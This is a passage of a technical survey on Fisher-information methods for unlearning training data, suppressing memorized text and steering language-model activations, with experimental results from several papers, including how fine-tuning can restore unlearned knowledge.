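In a small image classifier that had to forget 100 of its training images, the noise raised the error on those images from 0 to 23.3 percent, close to the 19.3 percent of a retrained model. But the error on new images also rose, from 14.4 to 19.8 percent.

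### Selective synaptic dampening

Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, compare each weight's diagonal Fisher value on the forget set, F_forget, with its value on all the training data, F_all. If F_forget is more than α times F_all, they multiply the weight by

β = min(λF_all / F_forget, 1)

and otherwise they leave it unchanged. Here are two weights under the settings they used for most of their tests, α = 10 and λ = 1.

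| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Value before | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fisher value on the forget set | 5 | 5 |
| Fisher value on all training data | 0.1 | 1 |
| Ratio | 50 | 5 |
| Value after | 0.016 | 0.8 |
| Estimated KL on the forget set (nats) | 1.5 | 0 |
| Estimated KL on all training data (nats) | 0.03 | 0 |

Both weights matter equally for the forget set. Shrinking the second as well would cause another 1.5 nats of change there, but it would do ten times as much damage on the training data as shrinking the first.

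At these settings, dampening shrinks every selected weight by at least 90 percent but leaves a weight with a ratio of 9.9 unchanged, although Foster and colleagues present it as a gradual alternative to deleting weights. The rule also assumes that zero is a good guess for what a selected weight would have been without the forget set.

When Foster and colleagues removed the class "rocket" from an image classifier with 100 classes, accuracy fell from 80.9 percent to zero on rockets but only from 76.3 to 74.5 percent on the other classes. The method dampened 1.7 percent of the weights and took two minutes. Fisher-scaled noise took eight hours on the same task and reduced accuracy on the other classes to 1.2 percent. The researchers also tested an attack that guesses from a model's outputs whether an image was in its training data. The attack flagged 93.4 percent of the rockets before dampening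 and 2.2 percent afterwards, compared with 1.0 percent for a model retrained without rockets.

These experiments cover only image classifiers. *Second-Order Information Matters* (2024) adapts the noise method to language models. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the diagonal Fisher or absolute gradients to decide how much of an unlearning update each weight receives.

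### Memorized text in directions of low curvature

Language models can recite long passages of their training data word for word. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, suppress this recitation without a list of passages to forget. Earlier research had found that the loss on a memorized example has high curvature, meaning it is unusually sensitive to small changes in the weights. But each memorized example is sensitive along its own directions, so averaging over a large dataset hides the effect. If reciting one passage depends on a direction with curvature 100 that only one training example in a million uses, that direction's average curvature is 0.0001, compared with 1 for a direction that every example uses with curvature 1. Memorized text should therefore depend on directions where the average curvature, as measured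 by the Fisher matrix, is close to zero.

The edit uses the same basis as CrispEdit, the eigenvectors of the K-FAC factors A and S. Here the factors are estimated from about 20 million tokens of training text, with labels sampled from the model. CrispEdit confines new changes to flat directions, while this edit removes the weights' existing components in those directions. It rotates each weight matrix into the basis, keeps the highest-curvature entries that together account for 60 percent of the total curvature, sets the rest to zero and rotates the result back.

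Merullo and colleagues edited two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo-2 7B. They gave the model 64 tokens from passages it had memorized and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. They also tested it on the last 8 tokens of famous quotations. One comparison method, Balanced Subnet, uses examples of memorized text to learn which individual weights to switch off. Another drops a matrix's smallest singular values without using a curvature estimate.

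| Model and method | Passages recited (%) | Quotations recited (%) | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, unedited | 99.9 | 99.9 | 19.0 |
| 7B, Balanced Subnet | 6.0 | 60.0 | 23.6 |
| 7B, singular values | 3.0 | 17.5 | 22.5 |
| 7B, K-FAC edit | 3.4 | 16.1 | 22.8 |
| 1B, unedited | 98.5 | 98.5 | 23.2 |
| 1B, Balanced Subnet | 3.0 | 57.0 | 25.4 |
| 1B, singular values | 3.2 | 39.6 | 26.9 |
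| 1B, K-FAC edit | 2.8 | 27.7 | 26.5 |

The K-FAC edit suppressed quotations that were not used to tune it, while Balanced Subnet mostly failed to do so. That comparison makes the case for curvature look stronger than it is, because dropping singular values did about as well in the 7B model, and the K-FAC edit had a clear lead on quotations only in the 1B model. The K-FAC edit also needed some memorized passages to choose which layers to edit.

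The edit damaged some abilities far more than others, as these 7B scores show.

| Percent correct | Unedited | K-FAC edit | Balanced Subnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Obscure facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| Trivia with the source article supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| Science questions with the key fact supplied | 88.8 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
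| Evaluating true/false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |

In one math problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as before but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the original model had memorized such sums or calculated them with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. The edit also harmed recall of facts, especially rare ones. Accuracy in naming a company's chief executive fell by 78 percent of its original value, while accuracy for common facts, such as a country's largest city, barely changed.

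A direction with low average curvature can still be important. Using Wikipedia text also left arithmetic unprotected in weight editing. Here the sample came from the model's own training data, but arithmetic still suffered because averaging over general text gives little weight to any skill that most of the text doesn't need.

In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with each layer's exact Fisher matrix instead of K-FAC. They trained a small image classifier on ordinary pictures plus 500 images of random noise with random labels, which it could learn only by memorizing them. Keeping only the top 45 or so eigenvectors in the first layer preserved nearly all of the classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures, while its accuracy on the noise images fell below 30 percent. In the last layer, the same procedure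 didn't separate the two kinds of image at all.

In a second classifier, trained with 10 percent of its labels wrong, Bernstein and colleagues found the clearest separation when they computed the Fisher matrix only on correctly labeled images. Someone with a real dataset may not know which examples are labeled correctly. The researchers also stress that this kind of edit weakens memorization in general and can't remove specific items.

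### Removing chosen knowledge with a KL budget

In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) use the natural gradient to remove chosen knowledge. Each step of their method, K-FADE, raises the loss on the forget set as much as possible while keeping the KL divergence on the retain set within a fixed limit. They set this limit by tuning a step size α, which corresponds to α²/2 nats before damping. They approximate the retain set's Fisher matrix F with K-FAC, usually in its eigenvalue-corrected form, and recompute the approximation before every step.

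One experiment applied eight steps to Zephyr-7B, using WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons or hacking, and compared the result with two published methods. RMU disrupts the model's activations on the forget set and keeps those on the retain set close to their original values in Euclidean distance. ELM trains the model toward harmless responses and directly penalizes KL divergence on retained text.

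| | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | General knowledge, MMLU (%) | Off-target KL (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 64.3 | 44.7 | 58.4 | 0 |
| ELM | 29.8 | 27.3 | 56.7 | 0.067 |
| RMU | 30.4 | 27.1 | 57.5 | 0.053 |
| K-FADE | 30.1 | 27.7 | 57.2 | 0.029 |

Guessing would score 25 percent on WMDP, so all three methods suppressed most of what the questions test. K-FADE caused about half as much off-target KL as RMU. McKinney and colleagues measured this KL on replies to 30,000 everyday instructions that they hadn't used to compute F, so it is a fair test of whether the protection carries over to other text. But KL is the quantity that K-FADE limits, and on MMLU the method had no advantage over RMU. Although the average KL was low, the model produced gibberish on a small group of prompts, mostly about viruses or hacking.

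When facts about invented authors were removed from a smaller model, a diagonal Fisher approximation could match K-FAC's forgetting only by changing the retained outputs much more. Including the forget set when computing the Fisher matrix also made the updates less selective.

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, replace these steps with a single formula. For a layer with weights W, they subtract a multiple of

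WΣ_f(Σ_f + Σ_r)⁻¹

where Σ_f and Σ_r sum the products aaᵀ of the layer's inputs over the forget and retain sets. If an input direction has a total squared size of 9 on the forget set and 1 on the retain set, the formula removes 90 percent of the layer's response to it. Kwon and colleagues prove that this is a natural gradient step on the size of the layer's response to the forget set, provided that K-FAC's output factor S is a multiple of the identity. The "Fisher" part is therefore only the input factor A, as in RegMean.

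On the invented authors, the method left Llama-3.2-1B with an exact-memorization score of 0.028, compared with 0.095 for the best method that uses repeated training. It took about two minutes instead of tens of minutes, but its privacy score was only 0.65, compared with 0.95 for the best of the other methods.

### Why removed knowledge returns

McKinney and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned models for 200 steps, which restored nearly all of the lost biology score. For RMU and ELM, even training on Wikipedia text was enough. K-FADE was the most resistant to training on Wikipedia, but not to training on ordinary biology papers. Adding the saved K-FADE weight change to the fine-tuned model lowered the score again, even after training on the forget set itself. A company that controls its model's weights can repeat this step after every round of fine-tuning, but the step doesn't protect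 a model whose weights are public. Merullo and colleagues ran no relearning test, but they expect that memorized text would resurface in their models too.

In a crude form of unlearning, Golatkar and colleagues deleted the row of a classifier's final matrix that produces the score for one class. The classifier could then never name that class, so its error there was 100 percent, but every earlier layer still recognized the images. Restoring the class requires relearning one row. Language-model methods that only rewrite prompts or adjust the output probabilities leave even more in place. According to *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026), they don't remove the target information, because the model's original weights are intact.

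Accuracy, KL divergence and the Fisher norm all measure outputs, so they can't show whether a model lacks a fact or has merely stopped producing it. The Fisher matrix is also a poor measure of how close a suppressed answer is to returning, for the same reason that it gives little weight to confident refusals. Raising the answer's probability from 0.0001 to 0.5 would produce a KL divergence of 0.69 nats, but the Fisher matrix's quadratic estimate from the suppressed state is 0.004 nats.

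Reading a model's internal activations can also miss knowledge that the model retains. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) translated the hidden states of unlearned models into vocabulary tokens and did not find the forgotten knowledge, but fine-tuning the models on a few samples from the forget set, or on related samples, fully recovered that knowledge.

A relearning test checks for remaining information by training the model briefly and measuring what it recovers. Golatkar and colleagues counted how many passes over the forgotten images were needed to restore performance. Models unlearned by reversing the gradient or by training on random labels recovered quickly. Models with Fisher-scaled noise took longer, closer to a model that had never seen the images. The noise had damaged the stored information itself, but it had also reduced accuracy. Their theory gives an upper limit on the information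 left in the weights, but for 100 forgotten images the limit was 33,400 nats, too loose to guarantee anything in practice.

The outcome of a relearning test depends on the training data. Fine-tuning on unrelated samples recovered nothing in *Beyond Forgetting*, but fine-tuning on Wikipedia text was enough to recover removed knowledge in McKinney and colleagues' test of RMU and ELM. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) suggests that the format of the data is one cause. Questions with the same sentence structure as the forgotten ones can bring the answers back even when they are about different people, while material about the same people in another format may not.

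Recovery also depends on the optimizer. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), plain gradient descent recovered nothing from any model, so passing that test would not have been evidence of robustness. Methods differed widely once the test used AdamW and included the forget set. After ten passes, a recovery score reached 0.999 for RMU and 0.752 for the most resistant method.

Some methods are now designed to resist relearning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also alters the minor components of a model's activations, the directions in which they vary least. Among checkpoints with nearly the same accuracy on questions whose answers they were meant to forget, those with this addition recovered less after fine-tuning. Similar accuracy after unlearning therefore doesn't guarantee similar resistance to relearning.

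## Steering the last hidden state

Unlike editing and unlearning, steering does not change a model's weights. The Fisher norm is easiest to use when the steering vectors are added to the last hidden state, because one can then compute the Fisher matrix H exactly from the output probabilities, without a Jacobian or an approximation such as K-FAC.

Two methods from 2026 steer the last hidden state. Dual steering changes the prediction of a single token, and MISVO (minimally invasive steering vector optimization) steers whole replies toward a higher score.

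### Two coordinate systems for one prediction

Two different vectors describe the same softmax prediction. One is the last hidden state λ. The other is the expected unembedding vector,

φ(λ) = Σ_y p(y) w_y

which is the average w̄ from the derivation of H. Two hidden states with the same φ always give the same probabilities, so φ identifies the prediction as well as λ does. A small change d in λ changes φ by about Hd. Park and colleagues call λ the primal coordinate and φ the dual coordinate.

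A straight line in one coordinate is usually a curve in the other. Suppose a vocabulary has only the tokens "walk", "walks" and "to", and we want to go from a prediction that favors "walk" to one that favors "walks". The token "to" has a probability of 20 percent in both predictions.

| Probabilities of walk / walks / to (percent) | Straight line in λ | Straight line in φ |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 79 / 1 / 20 | 79 / 1 / 20 |
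| A quarter of the way | 53.6 / 6.0 / 40.4 | 59.5 / 20.5 / 20 |
| Halfway | 23.5 / 23.5 / 52.9 | 40 / 40 / 20 |
| End | 1 / 79 / 20 | 1 / 79 / 20 |

The line in φ averages the probabilities, while the line in λ averages their logarithms and rescales the result to sum to one. Averaging logarithms favors tokens that are reasonably likely at both ends, so "To" becomes the most likely token halfway along, although it is no more likely at the end than at the start.

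Park and colleagues compare the line in λ to a logical AND and the line in φ to an OR. They tested both on MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions to images and also uses a softmax. Halfway between "a black dog" and "a white dog", the line in λ favored pictures of a black-and-white dog, while the line in φ spread the probability over pictures that suited either caption. A language model has far more tokens than dimensions, so it usually can't produce the exact average of two predictions. The line in φ then gives the closest prediction the model can produce, as measured by the KL divergence from the average.

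### Dual steering

A linear probe is a vector β that reads a concept from the hidden state. It estimates the probability of the concept, such as a verb being in the third person, as σ(β·λ + b), where σ is the logistic function and b is a constant. Euclidean steering adds a multiple of β to λ. Park and colleagues argue that this confuses two kinds of vector, because a probe measures hidden states and so belongs with the dual coordinates. Dual steering adds it there:

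φ(λ_t) = φ(λ₀) + tβ

In the three-token example, the probe is the row for "walks" minus the row for "walk". Adding t times this difference to φ moves t of the probability from "walk" to "walks" and leaves "to" at 20 percent. If the row for "to" is equally far from the other two rows, adding the same probe to λ changes the probabilities as shown in the other column of the table.

Dual steering also solves an optimization problem. Among all hidden states λ with a required value of β·λ, it finds the one whose prediction has the smallest KL divergence from the original prediction. By the earlier identity for softmax distributions, KL(p_λ₀‖p_λ) equals A(λ) − λ·φ(λ₀) plus a constant. Its gradient with respect to λ is φ(λ) − φ(λ₀), which must be a multiple of β at the constrained minimum. This condition is the dual steering formula, and it holds for steps of any size.

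This result concerns the total change in the prediction, which includes the intended change. To show that dual steering also minimizes the change in everything else, Park and colleagues need two assumptions. The probe must be perfect, so that β·λ alone determines the probability of the concept. The concept must also divide every pair of matching tokens in the same ratio. For example, if "walks" gets a tenth of the probability that "walk" and "walks" share, "runs" must get a tenth of what "run" and "runs" share. The total divergence then splits into two parts:

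total KL = (original probability of all the pairs) × (KL of the concept) + off-target KL

The required probe value fixes the first part, so minimizing the total minimizes the off-target KL.

The proof depends on measuring KL from the original prediction to the steered one. In the opposite order, the first factor becomes the probability of the pairs after steering, which a method can lower by moving probability to unrelated tokens. Adding a vector to λ minimizes this reversed divergence if the concept is a linear function of φ, which helps explain why Euclidean steering leaks probability to other tokens. Halfway along the paths in the table, the divergence from the original prediction is 0.50 nats for the dual path and 0.73 for the Euclidean path. The reversed divergence is 1.20 for the dual path and 0.97 for the Euclidean path. So for large steps, which path is less disruptive depends on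 the order. KL from the original prediction is large when steering suppresses common outputs, and the reversed divergence is large when steering produces outputs that used to be rare.

### Computing the dual step and testing it

The vector φ is an average of unembedding rows, so it can't move outside the region that they enclose. If the model puts nearly all its probability on "father" and "uncle", H hardly varies in the direction from "father" to "mother", and no small step in λ produces the required step in φ. Park and colleagues therefore take many small steps with damping. At each step they solve

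(H + αI)v = β

and move λ a fixed Euclidean distance along v. Without damping, v is the natural gradient direction for the probe. With damping, the first steps spread probability over more tokens, after which H does vary in the direction of the concept. In Gemma-3-4B, they compute H from the 20,000 most likely of about 262,000 tokens and solve the equation with 20 iterations of conjugate gradient. They stop when the concept's probability reaches 0.9999.

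The experiments covered three verb endings and English-to-French translation in Gemma, and changes of object or color in MetaCLIP-2. The probe was the average difference between two groups of examples, computed in either λ or φ. At each level of the concept's probability, the experiments measured the total probability of the matching pairs, the off-target KL, and how much the ranking of the other outputs changed.

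When the probe came from φ, dual steering preserved the other outputs better than Euclidean steering on all three measures. One prompt for Gemma ended with "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Steering toward third-person verbs with the Euclidean method moved much of the probability to "to" partway through, while dual steering moved it from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". With the caption "a photo of one cat", Euclidean steering toward dogs at one point ranked a picture of a cat with a dog first.

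The advantage was smaller when the probe came from λ. With this probe, Euclidean steering kept the total probability of the pairs nearly constant for several concepts and caused little off-target KL, although it still reordered the other tokens. Contrastive activation addition also uses an average difference between activations, so its directions may be less harmful than the theory of Euclidean steering suggests.

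The assumption of a perfect probe also failed in practice. For a given probe value, hidden states produced by dual steering usually gave the concept a lower probability than natural ones did. Park and colleagues compared the methods at equal concept probability, so this failure doesn't bias the comparison. But the tests cover only the next token, on prompts where matching tokens already had most of the probability. Two of the three measures are also closely related to what dual steering minimizes.

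### Steering whole replies with MISVO

Entesari and colleagues designed MISVO to improve a reply's score from a reward function, which could be a model of human preferences or a set of software tests. The usual baseline is best-of-N sampling, which generates N replies and keeps the one with the highest reward. MISVO uses the rewards to adjust the model between batches of replies. It learns a separate steering vector u_t for each token position t and adds it to the last hidden state there. The objective is

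expected reward − c · ½ Σ_t u_tᵀH̄_t u_t

where c sets the strength of the penalty and H̄_t is the average of H at position t over replies from the unsteered model.

The search starts with every vector at zero, so the first batch of K replies comes from the unsteered model. MISVO uses this batch to estimate H̄_t and keeps the estimate fixed. It then scores each reply and subtracts the average reward of the others in the batch. At each position, it subtracts the expected unembedding row φ from the sampled token's row, multiplies the difference by the reply's relative reward and averages over the batch. This average is an unbiased estimate of the reward gradient, and following it moves the hidden state toward tokens that appeared in better replies. MISVO subtracts cH̄_t u_t from the gradient estimate, takes a step and samples a new batch. After N rounds, it returns the best reply from any round.

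The method doesn't require a backward pass through the transformer or a differentiable reward function. But it applies the same vector at a given position whatever text came before. The fortieth token may be a comma in one reply and part of a name in another, and both get the same vector and averaged Fisher matrix.

### From token KL to whole-reply KL

The penalty is meant to approximate whole-reply KL, the sum of the expected per-token divergences. Changing u_t affects this sum in two ways. It changes the prediction at position t, and it changes which texts the model goes on to write. Entesari and colleagues show that the exact gradient is

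E[H_t(u_t)u_t] + E[∇log p(y_t) · L_t]

Here H_t(u_t) is the Fisher matrix of the steered prediction, and L_t sums the log-ratios between the steered and original probabilities of all later tokens. Both averages are over replies from the steered model.

Suppose a reply starts with "Yes" or "No", and the later steering vectors cause 2 nats of divergence after "Yes" but none after "No". Raising the probability of "Yes" by one percentage point then adds 0.02 nats to the whole-reply KL, on top of the change at the first token. A penalty that treats each token separately does not include this extra 0.02 nats.

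In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) point out the same omission in reinforcement learning. Summing token-level losses gives at best part of the whole-reply gradient, because it ignores how each token affects later ones. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) explains that whole-sequence KL weights each token by its own log-ratio and those of all later tokens, while token-level KL uses only the token's own log-ratio.

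MISVO leaves out the second term and replaces the first with H̄_t u_t. For small vectors this is justified, because the divergence at each later token is proportional to the square of its steering vector. The omitted term is therefore second order, whereas H̄_t u_t is first order. With V tokens in the vocabulary and B as the largest singular value of the unembedding, the error at position t is at most

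B³ ( 3‖u_t‖² + √V ‖u_t‖ Σ_(s<t) ‖u_s‖ + Σ_(s>t) ‖u_s‖² )

The three terms account for using a Fisher matrix from before steering, using replies from the unsteered model, and leaving out the effect on later tokens. Doubling every vector doubles the penalty's gradient but quadruples this bound. The bound also grows with the length of the reply, because the sums run over all the other positions.

### MISVO's results

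Entesari and colleagues tested four models on 500 prompts from SHP, a dataset of human preferences between forum answers, and scored the replies with a small reward model. They also tested three of the models on 120 programming problems from MBPP+, where the reward was the fraction of unit tests passed. Every method generated 256 replies per prompt for the two smaller models and 1,024 for the two larger ones.

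The other baseline is AISP, from *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025). It adds random vectors to the last hidden states and repeatedly shifts the average of these vectors toward those that produced high rewards. Its KL penalty compares distributions over steering vectors and reduces to the squared Euclidean length of the average vector divided by a constant. Comparing AISP with MISVO therefore partly compares Euclidean and Fisher penalties, but the two methods also search differently.

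| Task and model | Best-of-N | AISP | MISVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP reward, LFM2.5 (1.2B) | 8.70 | 9.09 | 9.29 |
| SHP reward, Gemma 3 (4B) | 9.10 | 9.27 | 9.56 |
| SHP reward, Llama 3 (8B) | 9.78 | 11.07 | 10.80 |
| SHP reward, Phi-4 (14B) | 9.81 | 10.00 | 10.25 |
| MBPP+ tests passed (%), LFM2.5 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 73.9 |
| MBPP+ tests passed (%), Gemma 3 | 73.9 | 74.2 | 76.1 |
| MBPP+ tests passed (%), Llama 3 | 73.3 | 70.8 | 73.3 |

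MISVO had the highest average reward in six of the seven settings, including a tie with best-of-N for Llama 3 on MBPP+. Its gains over best-of-N were well above the variation between the three runs on SHP, but close to it on MBPP+. Its replies scored about the same as best-of-N's on repetition and relevance to the prompt. In LFM2.5, the average reward of MISVO's batches rose during the search, so steering improved the model's typical reply as well as its best one. The average for AISP's batches fell in later rounds.

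These scores measure how well each method searches for a high reward. On both tasks, the same function chose and graded the replies, so the results don't show that people would prefer the SHP replies or that the programs would pass new tests. MISVO also took about twice as long per prompt as best-of-N and used about three times as much memory. In the same time, best-of-N could have sampled about twice as many replies.

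### How much comes from the Fisher penalty

The most direct test of the penalty used LFM2.5 on 100 SHP prompts. Entesari and colleagues kept MISVO's search, changed only the penalty, and measured KL at every token of the unsteered model's replies.

| Method | Reward | Euclidean length of all vectors | KL (nats per reply) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher penalty (MISVO) | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
| No penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162 |
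| Euclidean penalty | 8.39 | 48 | 0.92 |
| Penalty on sampled KL | 8.49 | 459 | 120 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 2,632 | 304 |
| Best-of-256 | 8.89 | – | – |

MISVO's average reward was 0.71 higher than that of best-of-256. Steering without the Fisher penalty gained 0.42, so the penalty contributed the other 0.29, or about 40 percent of the gain. This share is uncertain because rewards varied so much between prompts that each average has a standard error of about 0.3. The penalty had a much clearer effect on KL, which it reduced by 71 percent compared with unpenalized steering.

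The Fisher penalty beat the Euclidean penalty by 1.21 points, but the comparison is unfair because the Euclidean penalty kept the vectors very short. It allowed a KL of only 0.92 nats, compared with about 47.5 under the Fisher penalty, and its reward fell below that of best-of-256. Per unit of squared length, the vectors from both penalties caused a KL of roughly 0.0004 nats. The averages therefore show only that the Fisher penalty permitted longer vectors, not that it found less disruptive directions. A fairer test would weaken the Euclidean penalty until it allowed the same KL as the Fisher penalty, then compare the rewards.

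Approximating whole-reply KL more closely didn't help either. On 500 prompts, the fixed matrix H̄_t gave a reward of 9.26. Averaging H over replies from the steered model gave 9.06. Computing H from the steered model's predictions as well gave 8.92, even though that version matches the first term of the exact gradient. These were single runs. Penalizing sampled KL directly gave 8.35. Noise in the sampled gradient may explain the low score, but Entesari and colleagues did not determine the cause.

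MISVO is "minimally invasive" only compared with other strong steering methods. Best-of-256 can make any reply at most 256 times as likely, so its whole-reply KL is at most log 256, or 5.5 nats. MISVO's final vectors caused a KL of 47.5 nats, measured on replies from the unsteered model. That figure excludes any further divergence once steering changes the text. A theorem about small vectors gives little assurance when the vectors are large enough to have this effect.

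### What the last layer cannot do

Adding a vector to the last hidden state at one position changes only the logits at that position. Later tokens attend to activations from earlier layers, which the vector does not change, so the vector can influence later tokens only by changing which token is chosen at that position.

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) show how limiting this is. They used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train a single steering vector at one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer closed more than half of the accuracy gap between the base model and full training. Most of its effect was to make the reply start with "To". Adding that word to the unsteered model's prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama 3.1 8B, the favored word was "Step".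 Adding it worked better than the vector under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Sinii and colleagues suggest this is because a fixed vector also disturbs every later token. MISVO avoids that particular problem by using a different vector at each position.

Moving the vector one layer earlier gave a larger gain in accuracy, because the last transformer block could then process it. In the Qwen model, vectors at all earlier layers changed the final hidden state in similar directions (cosine similarity of at least 0.75), but the last-layer vector changed it in quite a different direction (about 0.21).

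The best layer for reading a concept may also differ from the best layer for steering it. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026), steering the emotion of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's output worked best at layer 19, but a probe detected the emotion best at layer 27. The word for the target emotion entered the model's top 50 candidates at about layer 23, and the paper suggests that later steering can no longer change the choice of token. This can't be a strict limit, since dual steering changes the choice from the last hidden state, but it fits the finding that vectors added at late layers have less computation left to act on.

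The Fisher correction also matters least at the last layer. Picozzi found that its advantage over Euclidean steps was largest at early to middle layers, where G is most anisotropic, and shrank toward the output. Most steering happens at such intermediate layers, as Wang and colleagues point out, and the Fisher norm requires the Jacobian there.

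## Steering intermediate layers with the pullback metric

At an intermediate layer, the direction that changes a behavior fastest may also change the rest of the output a lot, because later layers amplify some directions and shrink others. Wang et al. and Picozzi use the pullback metric G to find the step that achieves a chosen change in behavior with the smallest estimated KL divergence.

### The least-disturbing step

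Suppose we want to raise a score, such as a probe's reading of a concept or the log-odds of one answer over another. Let q be the gradient of the score with respect to the activation at the chosen layer. For a probe β on the last hidden state, q = Jᵀβ. A small step d raises the score by about qᵀd, so the problem is

minimize ½dᵀGd subject to qᵀd = ρ

This is the earlier natural gradient problem for a fixed improvement, with G in place of F. At the minimum, Gd is a multiple of q, and the constraint sets the length of the step:

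d = ρG⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q)

The step's estimated KL divergence is ρ²/(2qᵀG⁻¹q) nats. If G is the identity, the step becomes ρq/(qᵀq), which points along q and is the shortest step that achieves the change.

For example, suppose the activation has two coordinates, G is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.04, q = (1, 1), and ρ = 1.

| | Euclidean step | Least-disturbing step |
|---|---|---|
| Step | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.04, 0.96) |
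| Change in the score | 1 | 1 |
| Euclidean norm | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Fisher norm | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Estimated KL (nats) | 0.130 | 0.019 |

Both coordinates raise the score equally, but the second has much less effect on the output, so the least-disturbing step relies on it almost entirely. The Euclidean step causes 6.8 times as much KL divergence. In general this ratio is

(qᵀGq)(qᵀG⁻¹q) / (qᵀq)²

The ratio is at least 1 and, if the eigenvalues of G lie between m and M, at most (M + m)²/(4Mm). The example reaches this upper bound. But a strongly anisotropic G doesn't guarantee a large ratio. With q = (1, 0.1) the ratio falls to 1.23, and with q = (1, 0) the two steps are identical.

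Any other step that achieves the same change has a higher KL, by half the squared Fisher norm of the difference between that step and the best one. A steering vector can therefore point well away from the best direction without adding much KL, provided the difference lies in directions where G is small. For this reason, Wang and colleagues argue that cosine similarity to the best direction is a poor test of a steering vector.

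The formula requires inverting G, which is usually close to singular. If q has a component along a direction where G is exactly zero, the score could rise with no estimated change in the output distribution, and the problem has no sensible answer. If q has no such component, we can use the pseudoinverse, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and leaves the others at zero. Among steps that raise the score equally and have the same estimated effect on the output distribution, this selects the shortest.

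In practice, both methods add damping by solving (G + αI)v = q, which pulls the step toward q. In the example, α = 0.04 hardly changes the KL, but α = 1 raises it from 0.019 to 0.067 nats. Picozzi proves that the advantage over the Euclidean step, measured in the damped metric, can only shrink as damping grows.

### The FishBack algorithm

Wang and colleagues call their method FishBack. It steers the next token of a single prompt as follows:

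1. Run the model and record the activation at the chosen layer and the next-token probabilities.
2. Compute q from the probe, and G from the Jacobian and the Fisher matrix H of the last hidden state.
3. Solve (G + αI)v = q, with α equal to the median positive eigenvalue of G.
4. Keep the part of v at right angles to q, and combine it with q to form a direction whose cosine with q is fixed in advance.
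5. Move the activation a short distance along this direction, then repeat from step 2 at the new point, for 30 steps in all.

The fourth step departs from the formula. Wang and colleagues added it because v can have such a small component along q that reaching the target would take impractically large steps. In GPT-2 Small, the median cosine between v and q was 0.13 at layer 3, and they fixed the cosine at 0.3. In the larger models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, they fixed it at 0.5, although the median was between 0.68 and 0.87. In those two models, the rule therefore usually turned the step further from q than the solution of the equation was.

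This can lose much of the benefit. In the two-coordinate example, the best direction has a cosine of 0.73 with q. Forcing the cosine to 0.5 gives the step (−0.37, 1.37), which causes a change of 0.104 nats, more than five times the minimum and only a fifth less than the Euclidean step causes. FishBack's measured results may therefore understate what the formula can achieve.

### Solving without building the matrix

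FishBack computes the Jacobian directly for GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 dimensions. The 8B models' activations have 4,096 dimensions, so computing the Jacobian would take thousands of products at every step. For these models, FishBack instead computes Gv for selected vectors v. It first approximates Jv by running the later layers twice, with the activation shifted slightly forward and then backward along v, and dividing the difference in outputs by the distance between the two shifted activations. It then multiplies the result by H, using only the 1,000 most likely tokens, and applies Jᵀ with one backward pass.

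FishBack uses these products in a randomized decomposition to approximate the spectrum of G. It multiplies G by 70 random vectors, finds an orthonormal basis for the results, and multiplies G by each basis vector. It keeps the 50 largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors, and solves the damped equation within the space they span. The decomposition takes 140 products, or 280 partial forward passes and 140 backward passes.

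FishBack computes the Jacobian once per prompt and holds it fixed over the 30 steps, updating only H and q. Recomputing it at every step took about 30 times as much computation and gave worse results, which Wang and colleagues attribute to noise in the repeated estimates. The Llama experiments took 10.8 GPU-hours for 450 cases, or nearly a minute and a half per case. By comparison, applying an existing CAA vector takes almost no computation.

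Picozzi uses two other solvers. One applies conjugate gradient to exact products over the full vocabulary. The other keeps a set S of likely tokens and writes their Fisher matrix as BBᵀ. With M = JᵀB, the solution is

v = (1/α) [ q − M(αI + MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀq ]

The matrix to invert has one row per retained token, regardless of the model's width. Computing M takes one backward pass per retained token, so this solver is practical only when a few hundred tokens account for most of the probability. With either solver, the computation fit on a single GPU for models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

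### How anisotropic the metric is

Wang and colleagues summarize the spectrum of G with its effective rank. They divide the eigenvalues by their sum, compute the entropy of the resulting fractions and exponentiate the result. The effective rank equals the number of dimensions if all eigenvalues are equal, and it approaches 1 if one eigenvalue dominates.

| Model and layer | Effective rank (median) | Share of width | Largest eigenvalue divided by smallest |
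|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 3 | 18 | 2.4% | 95 million |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 6 | 29 | 3.7% | 71 million |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 9 | 117 | 15.2% | 50 million |
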